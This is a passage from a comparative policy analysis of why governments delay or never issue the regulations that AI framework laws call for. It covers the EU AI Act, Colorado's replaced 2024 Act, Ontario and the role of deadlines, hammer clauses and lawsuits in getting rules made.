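The missing tools justify some postponement of the duties they were meant to explain, but the EU had less drastic options. The Commission could have written common specifications during 2025, or the legislators could have let the duties start and delayed only the fines, much as South Korea did. The missing tools also don't explain why the EU weakened the training duty, which had already applied for almost eighteen months and did not need a harmonised standard. That change looks more like a concession to companies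 that found the original duty burdensome.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, with a start date of 1 February 2026. The Act aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, developers and users of these systems had a general duty of reasonable care, and the Act required annual impact assessments. People also had rights to notice, correction and appeal.

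Colorado's attorney general could make rules under the Act but did not have to. Rules might have specified what a good assessment looked like, but a bank that scored loan applicants would have had to assess its system every year even without them. On paper, this was the opposite of Ontario's approach.

The Act's weakness was political. Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis then called a special session, partly to consider the Act, but legislators agreed only to postpone its start to 30 June 2026. They still disagreed about its content, and a working group that included legislators and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices then tried to find a compromise.

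### A lawsuit and a replacement

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court as unconstitutional. Enterprise DNA, a business-training company, reported that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April and that the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that parts of the Act conflicted with federal authority.

Less than three weeks later, on 14 May, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions before they took effect. The lawsuit probably did not cause the rewrite, though it gave legislators another reason to finish it. They had been trying to revise the Act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and the replacement had broad support in both parties.

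| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | A "substantial factor" in an important decision | "Materially influence" an important decision |
| General duty of care | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | Required | Not required |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required by 1 January 2027 |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

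Under the new law, the bank must tell applicants that it uses an automated system. If the system materially influences a refusal, the bank has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can ask the bank to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, though the bank has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

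These are real duties, and an applicant may find a clear explanation more useful than an internal assessment that nobody outside the bank reads. But an applicant usually cannot tell from an explanation whether the system treats a whole group worse than others. The annual assessment was meant to make the bank look for such patterns itself. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed many of the original Act's important safety and testing requirements.

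### The rules due by January 2027

The new law requires the attorney general to make rules, by the day it takes effect, on the explanations people receive after an adverse decision and on their rights to correction and human review. He had seven and a half months to do so. His office describes its timetable in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. It planned to issue a revised draft by 23 September but did not issue it until 6 October, and it held a hearing on 26 October. It also chose to write rules for a new chatbot safety law, although the legislature had not required any.

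Business groups soon asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rules should not bind anyone until at least twelve months after their final publication. The attorney general had kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind the attorney general later and gave companies nothing definite to plan around. The complaint is fair, particularly because the final rules were likely to appear only shortly before the law took effect. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

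The January date was still in place on 20 November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The duties are in the statute, so the bank will have to notify applicants from 1 January even if some rules are late. Enforcement is less certain. The legal news site LawFuel wrote in June that enforcement depended on the rules, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that it was still suspended in October because of xAI's case.

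### The pressure in Brussels and Denver

In both the EU and Colorado, companies argued that the law would burden them and hold back innovation, and they gained support as the starting date approached. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats the EU's agreement to delay as one sign of the concern about overregulation that led to Colorado's rewrite. The EU institutions reached that agreement only in May 2026, after Colorado's working group had finished, so it can't have started the rewrite and at most made the final vote easier to defend.

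The main difference was that opponents of the EU Act could point to missed deadlines and unfinished standards. More time was therefore the natural compromise, and the EU kept most of the high-risk duties. Colorado's Act did not rely on unfinished standards in the same way. Its opponents objected mainly to its requirements, and more time could not settle those objections. They also had help that European companies lacked: a governor who had doubted the Act since signing it, a court order suspending enforcement, and a federal government that was trying to override state AI laws.

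The fixed dates still meant that opponents in the EU and Colorado needed a majority for a new law to stop the duties, which would have started if legislators had done nothing. British ministers, by contrast, could abandon age verification in 2019 by not bringing it into force. Supporters of regulation in the EU and Colorado could bargain over the terms of the new laws. In the EU, they kept the registration duty and gained a ban on AI-generated sexual images. In Colorado, the attorney general now has to write rules that the 2024 Act had made optional.

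## Why governments leave framework laws empty

The laws compared here range from Ontario's Act, which still has no AI regulations, to the EU Act, whose most important duties legislators postponed. Each delay in the table runs from the legal deadline to the final rules unless the table gives other dates.

| Law | Left for later | Deadline | Consequence of missing it | Outcome by early December 2026 | Delay in months |
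|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, AI sections of the 2024 Act | Which bodies have duties, when, and most requirements | None | None | No AI regulations | No deadline; 22 since commencement |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | The meaning of "high-impact system" | None | None | Bill died in January 2025 | Not applicable |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | The number of users that brings a service under the law | None | None | At second reading in late August | Not applicable |
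| Britain, Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 | Regulator, guidance, coverage and start date | None | None | Never fully in force; repealed in 2023 | No deadline; 99 from assent until its replacement applied to all platforms |
| Britain, Online Safety Act 2023 | Codes of practice | 18 months from assent | Ofcom could extend the period | Children's codes published in April 2025 | About 0 |
| United States, AI in Government Act | Guidance to agencies | September 2021 | None | Issued in March 2024 | 30 |
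| California, first 12 privacy subjects | Regulations | July 2022 | None automatic | Completed in March 2023 | 9 |
| California, automated decisions | Regulations | July 2022 | None automatic | Approved in September 2025 | 38 |
| Peru | Almost all specific duties | November 2023 | None | Decree published in September 2025 | 22 |
| Italy, main decree | Authorities, penalties and training | 10 October 2026 | The power expires | Issued on 7 October | 0 |
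| Italy, liability decree | Rules on suing for harm | 10 October 2026, unless extended | The power expires | Adoption unconfirmed | Unknown |
| South Korea | Thresholds, exceptions and methods | None for the decree; the Act started in January 2026 | The Act would have started incomplete | Signed the day before the start | 0 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Technical standards and guidelines | August 2025 and February 2026 | None; the Commission could write substitute standards | Most standards unfinished; duties postponed | 12 to 16 for the duties |
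| Colorado, 2024 Act | Nothing essential | The Act was to start in February 2026 | Not applicable | Replaced before it started | 11 until the new law starts |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Rules on explanations, correction and review | January 2027 | The statutory duties start anyway | Rules in draft when last reported | Not yet due |

Japan's law is not in the table because it has no binding duties that depend on future regulations. Ontario's is the only law in the table that has been in force for a long period with no regulations on an entire subject. In most of the others, the rules came late or legislators changed the law before its main duties started. Explanations of why a government issues no rules at all may therefore not explain delays well.

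### Eight explanations and how to test them

A minister who has not issued a required regulation might be cynical, short of staff or unsure what to write, and it is easy to assign a motive afterwards. To make the explanations testable, the next table lists a fact that would count against each one.

| Explanation | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic legislation | Passing the law earns the credit, so the government loses interest afterwards | The government spends heavily on preparing the rules |
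| Shifting blame | Legislators give an unpopular choice to someone else, who takes the blame | They give it to their own leaders, or try to take it back |
| Avoiding rules on itself | A government delays rules that would bind it | Rules on companies are just as late |
| Industry pressure | Companies obtain delays or cuts while few people are watching | The delay began before companies objected, or they wanted the rules |
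| Lack of expert staff | The regulator cannot do the work | The same office works quickly when someone insists |
| Turnover | New ministers drop their predecessors' work | The delay happens under one government, or a new one finishes the rules |
| Waiting for others | The government needs foreign laws or technical standards first | Nobody can name what it is waiting for, or it has already arrived |
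| Uncertainty about technology | Nobody yet knows what a sensible rule would be | Simple rules that do not depend on the technology are missing too |

Several of these can be true of the same law.

### Credit for the law, blame for the rules

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that a regulatory law can reassure a large, unorganised public that someone has dealt with a problem, while small organised groups go on bargaining over what the law will do in practice. If he was right, a government gets most of the credit when the law passes and has little to gain from issuing the regulations it calls for.

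There is good evidence that governments feel pressure to pass laws before they have settled the details. Jessica de Mounteney, the British government's chief legislative drafter, described "a constant pressure to do something" to the Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee, whose *Inquiry into Framework Legislation and Henry VIII powers* reported in 2025. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, sees a particular risk just after an election, when new ministers want to show they can act quickly. Its *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) also found that a department may introduce a framework bill because it has a slot in the legislative timetable but is still arguing with other departments about the policy.

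The AI laws do not fit the election pattern well. Canada's government introduced AIDA nine months after an election, and Ontario's introduced its bill almost two years after one. But Ontario fits the rest of Edelman's theory better than any other case. Its government announced AI safeguards in 2024 and two years later was still promising only to "consider" requirements for the wider public sector. However, the theory fits only part of Ontario's Act, because the cabinet did make the less prominent regulations on cyber security and pupils' data.

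Britain's age-verification law is a clear counterexample, because the government spent public money preparing it and took the guidance through both Houses. Ministers who wanted only the credit would have had no reason to do this. Peru's government also went well beyond a gesture by writing 36 articles with specific prohibitions, although it provided no new money to carry them out.

Morris Fiorina, another American political scientist, offered a different reason in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982). Legislators who regulate directly take the blame for the costs. If they leave the choice to an agency, some of the people who dislike the result will blame the agency instead. Legislators also give up some of the credit, but they may still prefer to delegate.

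Fiorina's theory fits most of the AI cases poorly. Ontario's legislature left the choice to the cabinet, whose members lead the majority party in the same legislature, so the party would still be responsible for an unpopular regulation. In California, voters created the agency and gave it the task directly. When the agency drafted broad rules on automated decisions, a group of legislators complained that it was doing their job, though under Fiorina's theory they should have been glad to leave it alone. Canada's Bill C-34 fits better because it would leave the design of children's safety features to a new commission. But the cabinet would still decide which companies have to comply, which is likely to be one of the most contentious decisions.

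### Rules that would bind the government

Ontario's AI sections and the American AI in Government Act both concern the public sector, and their rules are missing or came very late. A government that writes rules for its own use of AI gives auditors and opponents something to measure it against. AIDA, which was aimed at businesses, exempted federal institutions. Ontario's cyber security regulation covers universities, hospitals and school boards but not ministries.

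Yet rules for companies were no quicker. California's regulations on automated decisions came even later than the federal guidance, and British ministers never brought the duty on pornography sites into force. Peru set the same first date, September 2026, for its ministries and its banks. Ontario's government wrote a detailed directive for its own ministries but left hospitals and municipalities without one, which is the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

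The directive does suggest that governments are readier to adopt internal policies, which they can change privately, than law. Even this narrower explanation is doubtful in Ontario, where the Act has no fines and protects decisions from challenge, so a regulation would have had few drawbacks for the government.

### Industry pressure

Far fewer people follow a consultation on draft regulations than a vote in parliament, so companies that can pay lawyers to respond should have more influence at that stage. Edelman expected organised groups to do well there.

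The evidence for this is good, but it mostly concerns what the rules contain and when regulators enforce them. California's agency narrowed its draft much as business groups had requested, and South Korea's ministry suspended fines after companies asked for time, but both places do have rules. The main campaign against California's rules on automated decisions also began after the agency had already missed its deadline.

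Elsewhere, companies wanted the regulations or had no stake in them. Canadian businesses complained that AIDA was too vague. British age-check companies sued because ministers would not bring the law into force, and the pornography industry was ready for it. Nobody has produced evidence of lobbying against AI rules for Ontario's hospitals or municipalities. In the EU and Colorado, companies did win delays, but through signed letters and public votes in the legislature.

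The lack of visible lobbying in Ontario is weak evidence against the theory, though, because under that theory pressure at this stage is hard to see. A firm that sells software to hospitals, for example, could have raised its concerns with officials without leaving a public record.

### Staff, ministers and governments

Staff shortages are the most convincing explanation for some of the missed deadlines, most clearly at California's new privacy agency and the American personnel office. But Peru already had a responsible office when its Congress passed the law, and Britain's film classification board was ready to start when ministers cancelled the scheme.

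Changes of government explain two of the most complete failures. AIDA lapsed when Justin Trudeau's resignation ended the parliamentary session, and Nicky Morgan abandoned age verification less than three months after replacing the minister who had promised it. In South Korea, a new government finished the decree on time, but its own side had helped to write the Act. Turnover seems to threaten a law most when only one minister or party backed it.

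A change of government cannot explain the delays in Ontario, Peru or California, where the same premier, president and governor were in office throughout. A new government could even fill an empty law. The Hansard Society warns that ministers of a different party may use a power decades after parliament granted it, for purposes nobody had in mind at the time. This could happen in Ontario, because its AI sections have no expiry date.

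### Waiting for standards and for the technology

The EU is the best example of a government waiting for something specific, in this case unfinished technical standards. Canada also had a reason to watch the EU in 2022. Work done elsewhere can also speed up a government's rules, as the EU Act did for Italy's main decree.

Waiting for foreign laws or standards explains a government's delay less well once they have been published. The EU published the final text of its Act in 2024, but Canada's government then lost interest in a general AI law of its own. Ontario's government has not named any standard or foreign law it needs before acting, and its own directive already contains principles it could adapt.

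Uncertainty about the technology makes some rules hard to write, but it does not seem to be the main obstacle in Ontario. There is no agreed way to measure whether every kind of high-risk system is accurate enough, and South Korea's ministry was still working out what counts as a "significant" effect on people's rights months after its Act began. A duty to list a hospital's AI systems is much easier to write. If uncertainty were the main obstacle, Ontario should have introduced easy duties like this first, but it has introduced none.

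Canada provides the clearest evidence that uncertainty about AI is not a general excuse for leaving a framework law empty. The government listed the high-impact uses in its 2023 amendments, even though ChatGPT had made the technology more complicated by then. The main change in its favour was that it had done more work on the policy, under pressure from a parliamentary committee.

### When the same officials acted faster

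The eight explanations are hard to separate by comparing countries, because countries such as Peru and Britain differ in almost every way. Comparing cases within one government is more revealing.

The White House budget office missed Congress's deadline for AI guidance but met the president's deadline. Ontario's government made two regulations under the Act, neither of them on AI. Britain's government spent two years preparing age verification and cancelled it after a reshuffle, although the regulator and the websites had not changed.

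In each comparison the legal powers stayed the same or nearly so, and staffing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the people in charge seem to have wanted one result more than the other. This reasoning is circular if the only evidence of a lack of interest is the lack of rules. The American case avoids that problem best, because the president's order is separate evidence of what the White House wanted. In Britain, too, the new ministers announced that they preferred a different law. The evidence from Ontario is weaker, because AI is harder to regulate than cyber security and the government may have started with the easier subjects.

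Low political priority therefore seems to be the best single explanation for rules that are never issued, while staff shortages and unfinished standards seem to explain more of the ordinary delays. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and evidence from a minister's private papers could overturn it.

### The case for delegating

Parliaments could not function without delegation, so its use is not suspicious in itself. *Democracy Denied?* (2021), by the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, quotes the first report of the committee's predecessor, from 1993, which accepted that detailed rules need changing from time to time and that a new Act for every change would place "impossible burdens" on Parliament. A British inquiry in 1932 had also found "definite advantages" in delegation.

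Suppose a legislature writes an accuracy test for medical AI into a statute, and two years later researchers show that systems can pass it while failing on real patients. A regulator with the necessary power can replace the test in months, but a legislature has to find time for a bill that may be competing with a budget or a health crisis, and opponents can use the occasion to reopen the rest of the law. Until the bill passes, hospitals must keep applying a test known to be flawed.

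Rigid statutes have caused similar problems in other fields. Scotland's legal complaints body told the Scottish committee that its 2007 governing Act prevented it from handling individual clients' complaints as it thought best when a law firm collapsed. Colin Reid, a law professor, told the same inquiry that framework legislation was "eminently sensible" where knowledge or conditions will soon change.

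Sometimes a government cannot know in advance what rules a law will need. In 2018 British ministers asked for powers over electric vehicle charging points, explaining that the market was too new to tell which parts would need regulation. The Lords committee, normally a severe critic of such bills, accepted the approach but wanted tighter definitions. The Hansard Society lists AI among the fields where a framework bill can occasionally be necessary.

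Political scientists have also found reasons to delegate other than evasion. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied major American laws passed since the Second World War. In their account, Congress can either write the detail itself, which takes time and expertise, or delegate and risk the executive pursuing different aims. They found that Congress left the executive more discretion in technically complicated fields and less when the other party held the presidency.

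In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared health laws across American states and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. They found that legislators wrote more detailed laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to draft them. Governments with a single-party majority tended to pass shorter, vaguer laws, because their supporters in parliament had less reason to limit ministers' discretion.

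That fits several AI laws. Ontario's government had a majority and passed a very open Act. In South Korea the opposition controlled the Assembly, and the Act named ten high-impact areas and set its own starting date. Canada had a minority government in 2022, and members of Parliament pressed the minister until he offered to put the definition in the bill.

These theories and the argument from flexibility explain why a legislature leaves a choice to someone else, but not why that person then doesn't make it.

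### The House of Lords on skeleton bills

On 24 November 2021 two House of Lords committees published parallel reports criticising the growth of skeleton bills. *Democracy Denied?* came from the committee that examines the powers in bills, and *Government by Diktat* (2021) came from the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines the regulations made under those powers. Neither report opposed delegation in general. *Government by Diktat* accepted that new technology and constant news had put the slow process of ordinary lawmaking under strain.

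They object that Parliament has less control over regulations made after the Act has passed than over the bill itself. Members of the British Parliament can amend a bill, but with very rare exceptions they can only accept or reject a regulation. They almost never reject one. By the committee's count, the Lords had defeated the government on five such instruments since 1968. So when ministers move a choice from the bill to a regulation, Parliament can rarely amend it and is unlikely to reject it. The committees wanted "the principal aspects of policy" in the bill and only the detailed implementation in regulations.

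The House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded in 2018 that a government could not justify a skeleton bill with "generalised assertions of the need for flexibility" (Elliott and Tierney, 2018, *House of Lords Constitution Committee Reports on Delegated Powers*). The Hansard Society points out that ministers often present a false choice between a bare power and an Act containing every detail. A bill can contain a first set of rules and a power to update them.

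A skeleton bill may not even save time. Soon after the 2015 election, Britain's government introduced a childcare bill with almost no policy in it. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, then the chief drafter, told the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee that the bill "ground to a halt for months" while the government worked out the policy. AIDA was similarly held up by a long wait for its amendments.

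In July 2022, peers questioned ministers about the UK Government's replies to *Democracy Denied?* (2022) and *Government by Diktat* (2022). The hearing was published as the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee and Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Government responses to the DPRRC and SLSC's special reports* (2022). The chair called the replies "almost wholly negative". Mark Spencer, the Leader of the House of Commons, answered that the government had accepted 14 of one committee's 22 recommendations, ten of them only in part. He agreed that the main policy should normally be in the bill but would not promise that it would be. He also said he was not sure he recognised the term "skeleton" bill.

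Baroness Evans, his counterpart in the Lords, gave the better defence. She argued that in fast-moving fields such as digital technology, a government that is too prescriptive may have to change its Acts "time and time again". Lord Lisvane replied that Parliament should approve the aim and leave the method to regulations, and Spencer said they agreed. The real disagreement was about who decides what counts as an aim. For instance, whether an AI law covers hiring decisions looks like a matter of policy, while the format of the notice to applicants does not.

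In the House of Lords' *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord True, for the government, declined to label bills as skeletons because the term was hard to define, but he endorsed a former minister's statement that broad powers "should not be a tool to cover imperfect policy development". The Scottish committee agreed in 2025 that a lack of policy work was generally no excuse. It also rejected the argument that a bill can omit content because the government will work it out with the people affected after the framework passes, an approach called "co-design". In July 2026 the Lords committee was still objecting to broad powers, including those over access to the railways, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Lords Committee Warns Railways Bill Powers Are “Wider Than Necessary”*.

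The peers mainly feared that ministers would use broad powers with too little scrutiny, whereas in Ontario nobody has used such powers. The two problems feel different to a hospital patient, who is covered by a rule that elected members never properly debated in the first case and by no rule in the second. Both problems arise when a legislature passes a law without settling its main policy.

### What the comparison cannot show

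This comparison includes only cases that lawyers, journalists or regulators wrote about, and people write more about laws that have gone wrong. An AI statute whose regulations appeared promptly would be easy to miss, so the comparison probably exaggerates how often governments fail to issue them. It may also miss some failures, because a small country's forgotten framework law might attract no comment.

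Nobody appears to have systematically counted AI laws and the regulations they require. A useful count would list every power to make regulations in every AI statute, record whether the government had to use it and by when, and give the date of each regulation. The Stanford researchers' check of 45 American federal requirements comes closest, but it covers only requirements that one government set for itself.

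Counts of framework laws in general show how difficult the work would be. Richard Whitaker, a political scientist whose figures the Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee cites, found an average of 0.7 skeleton bills a year at Westminster from 1991 to 2015 and 2.1 a year from 2016 to 2023. In Wales, he classed 43% of the primary legislation introduced between May 2021 and March 2024 as framework law. In the Scottish Parliament, he classed four government bills out of 40 as framework bills, while the Scottish Government named five, and only three were on both lists. His figures cover the bills but not how many of the missing regulations were eventually made.

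Most of the AI laws are also recent. Ontario's AI sections have been in force for 22 months, and Peru's government took 26 months to make a regulation. If Ontario's cabinet makes one in 2027, the province will look slow, and the case for calling its law symbolic will be weaker. The British and American cases are more informative because enough time has passed to see how they ended.

Governments' motives are the hardest thing to establish. The reasons ministers give in public, such as the need to consult or to get things right, may be sincere, incomplete or false, and ministers rarely announce that they have lost interest. With eight explanations and only about a dozen laws, more than one explanation will fit almost any case. Cabinet papers might settle the matter, but they usually stay closed for many years.

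## Which legal safeguards get rules made

When a legislature passes a framework law, it can decide what happens if the minister makes no rules. Shapiro and Glicksman (1988), in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and the Quiet Revolution in Administrative Law*, separate two choices that a legislature can delegate: whether to regulate, and how. Ontario's Act gives the cabinet both. A legislature can take back the first choice, at least on paper, by setting a deadline, and part of the second by writing a rule into the law itself.

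| Device | If the government does nothing | Effect on an Act in force without regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory deadline | The government is late but must still act | Gives critics and courts a date |
| Hammer clause | A stated rule starts automatically | Fills the gap |
| Lawsuit | A court may set a new date | Helps only if the government had a duty to act |
| Automatic repeal | Provisions that never started disappear | None |
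| Automatic commencement | The Act starts anyway | None |
| Sunset clause | The Act or the power ends | Removes the chance of rules |
| Minimum duty in the Act | People must obey it anyway | Means the Act is not empty |

Most of the research on these safeguards is American. Congress often sets deadlines for agencies run by a president from the other party, whereas a majority government in Canada or Britain would have to vote to impose a deadline on itself.

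### Statutory deadlines

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled data on American rule-making from the late 1980s to 2003 that later writers still use. About 8% of the rules had a statutory deadline. Agencies met only 27% of these deadlines, according to *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress. Also citing this study, Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for the most significant rules.

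Other things being equal, agencies still finished rules about 100 days sooner when they had a deadline. The average rule took 511 days. The true effect could be larger, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which may take longer anyway.

The effect of deadlines could also be smaller. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) studied federal laws from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014. It found that Congress set more deadlines when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still when they had a deadline. Deadlines therefore seem to work best when the executive already wants the rules and the legislature least needs deadlines.

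These averages cannot include rules that agencies never finished. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Doherty (2019) treats such rules as the extreme form of missing a deadline, and argues that agencies weigh what is politically feasible against what their staff can manage. There is some evidence that agencies usually do finish late rules. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, but had completed most of them by then.

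The best-known recent test is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The act required 398 rules, and the law firm Davis Polk published a count each July in its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) and *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014).

| July | Deadlines passed | "Missed" | "Met" | All required rules now final |
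|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 221 | 136 (61.5%) | 85 | 123 |
| 2013 | 279 | 172 (61.6%) | 107 | 158 |
| 2014 | 280 | 127 (45.4%) | 153 | 208 |

InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes the firm's definition of a missed deadline, which is that the rule was due and still unfinished on the day of the count. A rule finished two years late therefore moved from "missed" to "met", so the table does not show that agencies became more punctual. Only one new deadline passed between July 2013 and July 2014, and the improvement came from agencies finishing at least 45 overdue rules. After four years, agencies had still not proposed 96 of the 398 rules.

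Congress had set the law's first anniversary as the deadline for many of the rules, although an average rule takes about 17 months. The firm projected that agencies would miss 105 deadlines in the three weeks before that anniversary. An agency that cannot meet most of its deadlines has to choose which to miss, and it can no longer tell from the dates which rules Congress considers most urgent.

A deadline may also apply to an office that lacks the final say. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes food-safety rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted and sent to the White House for review. The reviewers had at most 120 days but kept the drafts for a year, and they let the FDA proceed only after it removed some testing and monitoring requirements. The FDA published its proposals exactly a year after the statutory deadline. In Ontario the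 cabinet makes the main regulations, so a deadline could apply to the body with the final say.

An ordinary deadline is safer than it looks, because a rule made after it has passed can still be valid. In *Dolan v. United States* (2010), as Wu explains, the Supreme Court recognised a type of deadline that "seeks speed" without removing the official's power to act afterwards.

### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause automatically imposes a specified rule if the regulator misses the deadline. Congress wrote several into the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. Shapiro and Glicksman explain that it did so because legislators believed the EPA was acting too slowly or against the aims of its statutes.

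The Act banned companies from disposing of certain solvents and dioxins on land after 24 months. It banned a second group of wastes after 32 months, including liquids with at least 500 milligrams of lead per litre. The EPA could allow a method of disposal only by deciding that a ban was not needed to protect health and the environment. Later dates applied to disposal in deep injection wells and to most other wastes.

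These bans changed who gained from delay. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that buries solvents can keep burying them while the EPA is late. Under the 1984 Act, the company would have to stop if the EPA did nothing, so it had a reason to want a decision on time. Environmental groups could accept the default ban.

The EPA appears to have met most of this schedule. Its *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* lists five sets of rules for the wastes it already regulated in 1984, with a final date of 8 May 1990, and does not report missing that date. The EPA had six months to set treatment standards for wastes it classed as hazardous later, with no automatic ban if it was late. It missed those deadlines, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The EPA agreed to a new schedule, and after that case and another it issued four more sets of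 rules between 1991 and 1998.

This is unusually good evidence that hammers get rules made, because the agency, the statute and the type of work were the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the EPA knew the first list of wastes from the start, while the later wastes came after it had spent years on that list.

The second well-known hammer was milder. Congress's *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* gave the government 12 months to propose rules on food labels and 24 months to finish them. If the government missed the second deadline, its proposed rules would become final.

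The FDA published its main proposals on 27 November 1991, nearly three weeks late. It then missed the final deadline of 8 November 1992, so the proposals became the final rules by default. The FDA replaced them 59 days later, on 6 January 1993, as it explained in *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993). The default rules had not yet taken effect, so no company had had to change a label because of them.

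The FDA blamed the delay on circumstances outside its control, but argued that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by pushing everyone to settle their disagreements. The FDA is not a neutral judge of its own lateness, but its two-month delay was short compared with the average of more than a year, and it had reviewed over 40,000 comments.

The default in the 1990 design was the agency's own proposal, so an agency that proposed nothing would have faced no default. The 1984 design did not have this gap. Legislators who suspect that a minister wants no rules should therefore write the default into the Act.

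Congress can also remove a hammer before it takes effect. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (1994), a new law imposed a moratorium covering dietary supplements on 6 October 1992, a month before the labelling deadline, and the FDA left them out of its rules the following January. The new law had its own hammer, set for 31 December 1993. Two weeks before that date, The Tan Sheet reported, an FDA official said the agency "fully intends" to finish on time.

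Some hammers are financial. One spending law withheld part of the budget of certain Department of Transportation offices until they issued a final rule. Withholding money punishes the people responsible for the delay, but it may also leave them with fewer resources to finish the work.

The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective, and more effective than plain deadlines. However, Congress rarely uses them and presumably saves them for the rules it cares about most. There are too few cases to calculate a reliable success rate.

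### Lawsuits to compel rules

American law lets people sue an agency for action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but anyone suing over a missing rule must overcome three obstacles.

**The agency must have a duty to act.** In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that officials had to protect river herring, because the statute said they "may" prepare a plan. In 2017 another court refused to order the Interior Department to finish a review of its environmental procedures after more than six years. The department had to "continue to review" its procedures, but the court found no duty to finish.

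**The delay must be unreasonable.** Most courts use a test from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, usually called TRAC. They consider:

- how long the agency has taken, which matters most;
- any timetable that Congress has given;
- whether health is at stake, or only money;
- what other work the agency would have to put off;
- who suffers from the delay, and how much; and
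- any bad faith, although a court can find a delay unreasonable without it.

The results are hard to predict. In the TRAC case, the court excused a five-year delay over refunds to telephone customers, largely because the agency promised that it was now moving quickly. In 1992, after a six-year delay over cadmium, a toxic metal to which workers were exposed, the same court ordered a final rule within months. Courts often stop tolerating delay after two or three years, but a regulator with many other duties has a good defence.

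**A court can set a deadline for a rule but cannot write the rule itself.** In 2017, for example, judges gave the EPA 90 days to propose new standards for lead dust, eight years after the agency had agreed to consider them.

A statutory deadline greatly lowers the second obstacle. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which the EPA was six years late with regulations. The judge called the delay "egregious" and imposed new dates. Courts enforce deadlines for other duties too. Mastrodimos (2023) cites an order that gave the Department of Energy two years to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina.

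Even so, American courts disagree about whether they must enforce a deadline that an agency has missed. In 1999 one appeals court held that they must, because the law on late agencies uses the word "shall". The appeals court in Washington, DC, still weighs the TRAC factors. In 1991 it refused to order the FDA to decide on a generic drug, although the FDA had repeatedly broken a 180-day limit. The FDA was late with every application, so an order would only have moved one company to the front of the queue.

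A lawsuit to force the government to make rules under Ontario's AI sections would fail because those sections use "may". The Canadian and British decisions of 1970 and 1995 give little reason to expect Ontario judges to order the rules anyway. To make a lawsuit possible, the legislature would have to write "shall" and a date into the Act.

### Automatic repeal

Canada and Ontario both repeal old provisions that no government has brought into force. Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2008) requires the justice minister to give Parliament a yearly list of provisions that received assent at least nine years earlier but for which the government has still not chosen a starting date. The Act repeals every listed provision on 31 December of that year unless the government brings it into force or either House votes to keep it.

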